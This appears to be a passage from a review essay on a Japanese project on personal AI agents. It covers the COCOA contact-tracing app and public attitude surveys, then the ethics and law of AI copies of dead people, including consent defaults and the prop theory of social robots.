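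This fits his view that ordinary users judge the operator more than the technology. But a company that watches every agent could learn a lot about its customers, such as which clinics and lenders they deal with. The design includes no method for limiting what the company sees.

Narihara suggests that many agents might check one another, much as members of a profession do. That could reduce dependence on one company, although agents from the same developer might share a weakness.

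### COCOA

The project did not test the agent on users, but a related case is COCOA, a contact-tracing app that the Japanese government released in June 2020, during the pandemic. It was built on a system by Google and Apple. When two people with the app spent at least 15 minutes within a metre of each other, their phones exchanged random codes by Bluetooth. A user who tested positive could upload their codes, and other phones then checked whether they had received any of them in the previous 14 days. The app did not record names or locations.

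To prevent false reports, the government required users who tested positive to get a number from the health ministry's database of COVID-19 patients before reporting their result. Nakagawa suspects that this link to the database caused many of the app's repeated faults, and he thinks the government could have tolerated some false reports instead. The link also connected an almost anonymous system to sensitive medical records.

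By 24 August 2020 people had downloaded the app 14.64 million times, but only 386 had registered a positive test, although about 11,200 people were in treatment for COVID-19 that day. According to a press article that Nakagawa cites, eight in ten people who received a warning from the app at the end of August could not get a test. The government ended the app in autumn 2022.

According to Nakagawa, the app alone could have stopped the epidemic from growing once 60 percent of people used it, if 70 percent of those warned were tested and isolated within a day. His reading of the underlying simulation is too optimistic. In the simulation, the app must detect 60 percent of contacts, and it detects a contact only when both people use it. If users are spread evenly, 60 percent use detects only 36 percent of contacts, and detecting 60 percent takes about 77 percent use. At 20 percent use, the app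 detects 4 percent.

Users who cluster together do better, which supports his suggestion that workplaces and schools ask everyone to install such an app. He expects rules or peer pressure to persuade most people to install it, and argues that during an epidemic public health outweighs an individual's refusal. This position is defensible but hard to reconcile with an agent meant to let each person set their own terms.

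### What the public said

In 2021 the project surveyed attitudes to COCOA, medical chatbots and care robots that can hold a conversation. James Wright of the Turing Institute drafted the questions and revised them with Nakagawa, according to the project's annual report for that year. In Japan, 501 members of the public and 23 experts answered online. The British team put the same questions to about 30 people in interviews.

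The public split almost evenly on COCOA, as 246 people called it effective and 255 did not. If opinion in the whole population were exactly balanced, about seven in ten samples of this size would show a gap at least this wide. The experts split 12 to 11. Both gaps are too small to show which view was more common.

The survey also asked how much privacy had mattered in the decision to download the app. Of the 424 people who said it mattered, 200 had downloaded COCOA (47 percent), compared with 45 of the other 77 (58 percent). With so few people in the second group, chance could explain the difference. The full answers show a clearer pattern:

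| Importance of privacy | People | Had downloaded COCOA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 198 | 69 | 35% |
| Somewhat important | 226 | 131 | 58% |
| Not important | 47 | 27 | 57% |
| Not important at all | 30 | 18 | 60% |

Only those who called privacy very important stand out, with a gap of 23 points between them and everyone else that chance would almost never produce. But this does not prove that privacy worries kept them from downloading the app, since people who had not downloaded it may have given privacy as a respectable reason afterwards. When asked for reasons in their own words, non-users mostly mentioned faults or doubted that the app was useful, and few mentioned privacy.

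About half of the sample had downloaded COCOA, while the team put national use at about 20 percent. Nakagawa points out that the sample left out younger children and included many working people. The survey company also kept only people who had heard of the technologies in question, which probably contributed to the gap. The figures are useful for comparing groups within the sample, but not for estimating what the whole country thought.

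Only 21 of the 501 people had used a medical chatbot, which then meant a program that asked about symptoms and suggested possible illnesses or a suitable clinic. Of the other 480, 263 wanted to try one. Altogether, 350 people said they would trust a chatbot's advice, although 327 saw wrong information as a risk. At least 19 had confused the chatbot with an online appointment with a doctor.

When asked about data entered into a chatbot, 406 respondents wanted to decide who uses the data and for what purpose, and 408 thought people should be able to choose who stores it. This suggests a demand for control, but such questions are easy to agree with. Among the 217 people who did not want to use a chatbot, 43 doubted its ability or accuracy and only three mentioned privacy. People may like the idea of control but not want to spend time on it, which would be an argument for an agent that asks few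 questions.

A larger survey of 4,868 people in 2022 covered six uses of AI in medicine, courts and government. Nakagawa concluded that about 80 percent of people accept or want such systems, at least under some conditions. People did not have to trust a system to accept it. Only 21 percent of the public trusted a diagnostic chatbot, but no more than 12 percent said that nobody should use one. Some of the acceptance was poorly informed. The 73 percent who had never heard of AI that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime still gave their opinion on it.

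### The funder's evaluation

In May 2023 the funder's evaluators judged the project's results good overall. They particularly praised its analysis of trust and governance for personal agents, which they expected to influence policy and business and to serve as a reference for later research. They also credited the project with surveying whether society would accept such agents. This credit was generous, because the 2021 and 2022 surveys covered other systems, and only a separate survey, on avatars that remain after their owners die, dealt with agents.

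The evaluators' main criticism was that the project's twelve strands of work had stayed separate. For example, the surveys found that four in five people wanted to decide how others use their health data, but the design chapter does not use that finding. The evaluators also wanted a product that developers and users could apply themselves, such as a checklist based on the guidelines and the surveys.

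The Japanese title promised a way to achieve privacy, agency and trust "beyond culture", but the evaluators could not find a clear statement of it. They suggested separating what happens on global platforms from what national law controls. Nakagawa himself appeals to a cultural difference, arguing that Japan's animist tradition of seeing life in objects makes people there more willing than Europeans to treat AI as a companion.

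Sakura's group found some support for this in image searches. Searches in Japanese tended to return pictures of people and robots looking at something together, while searches in English showed them facing each other. But the group's survey of 1,057 people in Japan complicates the explanation. Only 12 percent felt that stones have life, and these people were more likely than others to say it is all right to kick a robot. The pandemic prevented most of the planned comparison with Britain, so the project could not establish how much the two countries differ.

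## What may be done with a person's data after death

When people die, they leave behind messages, posts and photos, many of them on the servers of companies such as Google and Meta. These data are their digital heritage. Japan's APPI generally stops protecting a person's data at death. Companies can now use the data to build a program that talks like the person who died.

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Nakagawa and Akiko Orita published a joint study of what should be allowed with a person's data after death. Orita had already surveyed people about their accounts. About half of the Facebook users she questioned in Japan, the United States and France wanted their posts deleted after their death, and in Japan 68 percent did. In another of her surveys, Japanese students wanted to erase their own accounts but keep those of friends and relatives. These wishes conflict, since each student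 is also somebody's friend or relative.

### How a company copies a dead person

The study describes a design by the British researcher Maggi Savin-Baden and her colleagues. A company collects years of a person's emails, voice messages, posts, locations and bank transactions, and an AI system learns a model of the person's behaviour from them. A language program then uses the model to write in the person's style, and an avatar can add a face.

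A digital copy of a dead person can answer new questions, whereas a memorial page only shows what the person left. Suppose a woman asks a copy of her father what he thinks of his football club's new manager, who arrived after he died. The program predicts an answer from his old opinions. The answer may sound exactly like him, but nobody can check whether he would have agreed with it.

The quality of the copy depends on the records. The makers of one early copy, Virtual Barry, worked with Barry for about two years while he was alive. They interviewed him, gave him a program that let him answer questions whenever he liked, and imported data from his phone and calendar. Most people leave a less complete record. Nakagawa and Orita point out that each item in a record shows a person at one time and in one setting, so a model may combine opinions that the person never held together.

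Someone also has to pay to keep the copy running. If the heirs do not, the copy has to earn money, which gives the company a reason to change it. The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi imagine two companies, one offering a faithful copy and the other a more entertaining version, and expect the second to sell better. They also cite a case from 2016, when the website Unilad published a picture of an open coffin at a funeral, along with a Snapchat filter for swapping faces with the dead person. Readers shared the article more than 7,500 times in under two days.

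Öhman and Floridi want such companies to follow rules like those of archaeological museums that display human remains. Nakagawa and Orita share the aim, but they doubt that calling for a ban would work, because they think the abuses come largely from human nature. They look instead for a limit that is ethical and that most people accept. Their argument against a ban is weak, since theft also comes from human nature and laws against it still do some good. But a ban would be easier to enforce if the public supported it, so it makes sense to ask people what they would allow.

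### What 2,749 people would allow

Nakagawa and Orita used an online panel of about four million people run by Intage, a Japanese research company. The 2,749 respondents were almost evenly divided between men and women, and their average age was 50.2. The survey offered eight possible uses of their own data after death:

- Anyone could read the data.
- An AI trained on their posts could answer other people's questions.
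- Others could add text to their posts.
- Others could add things to photos of them.
- Others could add things to photos they had taken.
- Others could retouch photos of them, for example to remove wrinkles.
- Others could parody photos of them.
- Others could alter photos of their funeral.

Respondents marked the uses they would accept under three payment rules: nobody is paid, their heirs are paid, or they themselves are paid while still alive.

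Under 10 percent of respondents would let the public read their data, 4 to 5 percent would let an AI answer in their place, and about 2 percent would allow the other uses, with parody the least popular. None of the eight uses came close to majority support. If that is the standard, the survey supports a rule much nearer to a ban than the authors' argument suggests, at least for people who have not agreed to any use. However, respondents were deciding about their own data, and someone who refuses a use may still accept that others choose it.

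Acceptance rose when the heirs received money and rose again when the respondents did. Nakagawa and Orita conclude that money has a strong influence. But the third rule, unlike the first, also stated that users had approved the arrangement while alive, so some people may have responded to this consent and not to the payment. A fair test would have offered consent with and without money.

Younger people were more willing to allow either use. If they were paid themselves, 19 percent of the 417 respondents aged 18 to 29 would allow reading (81 people) and 11 percent would allow the AI (44 people). If the overall figures also hold for this payment rule, at most about 8 percent of older respondents would allow reading and about 4 percent the AI. This could mean that acceptance will grow as today's young people age, or that people become more cautious as they get older. The authors acknowledge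 that a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Heavy internet users were also more willing, and many of them were young.

The survey also asked whether respondents would profit from a dead person's data if they inherited them or if the person had left no clear wishes. Of the 2,749 respondents, 381 (13.9 percent) said yes, yet 246 of them accepted none of the eight uses for their own data. Like Orita's students, these 246 had one standard for themselves and another for the dead. Many other people may too, but the survey does not show this directly.

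Some answers look contradictory, because many people who wanted companies to delete their accounts automatically also accepted some of the uses, which are impossible after deletion. Nakagawa and Orita think these people answered the two questions separately. They may instead have wanted deletion unless someone paid them, which would be consistent. The answers to the two questions were related, since people who wanted their accounts left alone were more likely to accept the uses.

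A more basic problem is that respondents may not have pictured what they were refusing. The authors knew of no Japanese company selling such services at the time. They cited a prediction that AI able to converse in ordinary language would develop over the coming decade, but it arrived much sooner. People who now talk to chatbots every day might be more willing to leave one behind, or more worried about it, so a new survey is needed to update the figures for the AI.

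### Consent and the choice of a default

The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki tested the effect of consent in August 2023. He asked 222 adults in the United States to imagine Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures. Participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable this would be. Iwasaki then told a randomly chosen half that Catherine had agreed to this and the rest that she had refused, and asked them all to rate it again.

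| What participants knew | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Her parents agreed, but her own wishes were unknown | 27% |
| Nobody's wishes were known | 11% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% |

The average rating was about two points higher when Catherine agreed than when she refused. Participants were randomly assigned to hear one version or the other, so the difference must come from her wishes. Every group received new information, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the gap comes from her agreement and how much from her refusal. Participants also judged only one story, in which friends wanted comfort and no company put the copy on public display.

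Even with Catherine's agreement, about four in ten participants did not call the copy acceptable. When they imagined themselves in her place, 28 percent would agree to it and 59 percent would not. Only 17 percent would agree as her parents. The 28 percent is far above the 4 to 5 percent in Japan who would allow an AI to answer for them. But Iwasaki described a private copy for friends, while Nakagawa and Orita described one open to the public, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries.

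Iwasaki also asked what the law should assume when someone leaves no instructions. An opt-in rule forbids a copy unless the person agreed, and an opt-out rule allows it unless the person refused. Under opt-in, people record their consent only if the benefit they expect from being copied is greater than the effort of recording it. Under opt-out, they record a refusal only if the harm they expect is greater than that effort. People who expect less benefit or harm than this record nothing under either rule, so whether they may be copied depends on the default.

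If F is the distribution of b across the population and b_f the average benefit to a person's family and friends, opt-in is better when

$$-\int_{-e}^{e}(b+b_f)\,dF(b)+e\big[F(-e)-(1-F(e))\big]>0.$$

The first term covers the people who do nothing, and it is positive if copying them would do more harm than good. The second is the saving from having fewer people record their wishes, and it is positive when firm opponents outnumber firm supporters. Since 59 percent were against being copied and 28 percent in favour, Iwasaki tentatively prefers opt-in.

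A large benefit to the bereaved could reverse this result. Iwasaki thinks such a benefit is unrealistic, because friends who respect a person's wishes would gain little from a copy the person did not want. The low figure for parents fits this view, although people imagining a death may want something different from people who have just lost a child.

The default matters because few people record their wishes. In a 2017 survey of 478 Israeli internet users, 18 percent knew of Google's or Facebook's tools for deciding who handles an account after death, and only 6 percent had set one up. An opt-out rule would therefore expose many people who object but never say so. An opt-in rule would disappoint some people who would have liked a copy, but their families would still have the original messages and photos if they kept access to the accounts.

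### Social AI as a prop in a game

Nakagawa's personal AI agent could record a person's wishes. Nakagawa suggests that the agent could keep following its stored conditions after the person's death if they remained valid. For example, if a woman had told her agent never to give her medical data to insurers, it could keep refusing after she died. The right response to a request she never considered is less clear, because the agent would have to guess what she would have wanted.

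The team also approached this problem through philosophy. In *AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team*, a 2022 poster, Nakagawa presents work on the moral status of social AI, meaning chatbots and robots that people treat as companions. The poster does not name the work's author, but the argument matches Takuya Mizukami's University of Tokyo doctoral thesis, *ソーシャルロボットの倫理の基礎づけ* (Foundations for the Ethics of Social Robots). Mizukami was a visiting scientist on the team.

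Some philosophers of technology extend moral agency to machines because machines influence what people do. Mizukami agrees that a robot can seem like an agent to its user, but objects that treating people and machines alike makes it unclear who is accountable for harm. He instead draws on the American philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. When children pretend that tree stumps are bears, Walton calls the stumps props. A stump behind a bush means that, in the game, a bear is hiding there, even if no child has noticed it.

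For Mizukami, a social robot is also a prop. When it tells its owner that it missed her, this is true in their game. Outside the game, the robot has no objective quality that would make it responsible for anything, so people remain responsible.

In the poster, Mizukami holds designers responsible for authorised games, which they intend, and for unofficial but natural ones, which ordinary users are likely to play anyway. A company that sells a chatbot for practising English, for example, should have considered that lonely users might confide in the chatbot about their illnesses. It need not answer for a user who treats spelling mistakes as secret orders, because that game is not natural. To judge such products, Mizukami draws on the way juries assess toys and novels, instead of relying only on engineering scores.

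The limit is sensible, but it depends heavily on what counts as "natural". A use that seems strange at launch may be common a year later, and the company may be the first to see this in its records. The company's responsibility could reasonably grow with that knowledge.

The science fiction writer Gengen Kusano also wants to use the philosophy of fiction to think about robots. But in *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ* (A Fiction-Theoretical Approach to Social Robot Ethics), Kusano (2022) argues that Mizukami's use of Walton's theory is wrong as a description. This matters for copies of the dead, because a grieving son who talks to a copy of his mother may feel that he has reached her, and then it is misleading to describe him as playing a game. Mizukami could still be right that the copy bears no responsibility, but that claim would need support other than the son's state of mind.

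The poster applies this work to copies of the dead and distinguishes portraying a person from deciding for them, though it only outlines the comparison. Suppose a family asks a copy of a grandmother about her childhood. The answers may be inaccurate, but the family can treat them much like scenes in a historical novel. The family then asks whether to sell her house, and the copy says yes. On Mizukami's account, her approval exists only in the game, but the sale is real. The relatives have made the decision themselves and cannot pass responsibility to her.

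The company may share that responsibility, because asking a lifelike copy of a grandmother for advice is a natural use of the product. The case would be different if she had left written instructions to sell the house, because software carrying them out would be following her own choice rather than the copy's prediction of it.

### Services and law up to 2026

Companies now sell such copies. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) describes Sun Kai, who talks every day to an AI avatar he made of his dead mother, and Super Brain, a company that sells "resurrection". Other services sign people up while they are alive. The customer provides the training data, and the family can talk to the copy once the company learns of the death. This handles consent better than copying someone who never agreed. But Creatives Unite's *An 'AI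 afterlife' is now a real option* raises the problem of what happens to the data, and to the bereaved, if the company closes.

Japan has no special law on these copies. Sekiguchi (2026) reports in *Japan bets old personality rights can handle the AI clone era* that the country is relying on personality rights, which its courts developed earlier, to deal with AI clones of voices and faces. Protection for the dead is uneven. According to Yoshinaga (2025) in *The Recreation of the Deceased by AI*, copyright lasts 70 years after death and criminal law protects a dead person's honour under certain conditions, but privacy rights are considered to end at death.

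In *よみがえる故人たち* (The Dead Who Come Back), the lawyer Kensaku Fukui thinks that Japanese law allows some recreations of the dead without anyone's permission. In practice, most projects obtain at least the family's consent. Family consent does not always satisfy the public, and some people called an AI version of the singer Hibari Misora blasphemous.

*Protection of Personal Information after Death* (2024) proposes extending the APPI to the dead. Relatives, or someone the person had chosen, could demand to see the data, correct them or stop their use, unless this went against the dead person's wishes. These rights would expire after a time. Families could use them to stop an unwanted copy, but if the person had left no instructions, they would still have to work out what he or she would have wanted.

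Other countries' laws differ widely. The EU's data protection regulation lets each member state decide whether to protect the dead. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes a 2022 Louisiana law that lets people block unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity, including digital replicas, for 50 years after death. *Who Owns the Dead?* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Salgado, 2026) contrasts France, which protects the dignity of the dead, with California, which treats their identity as property. Germany combines the two approaches. The paper recommends that Brazil, which is revising its civil code, adopt rules that start from what people decided before they died.

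Such rules would still have to cover people who died before anyone could ask them. Dakota Digital Academy's *Ghostbots harmful or a new afterlife* describes a father who received an alert about a new profile with the name and picture of his daughter, whose boyfriend had murdered her 18 years earlier. The profile belonged to a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users create characters to talk to. An opt-out rule would have allowed the chatbot because she had never refused, but an opt-in rule would have forbidden it.
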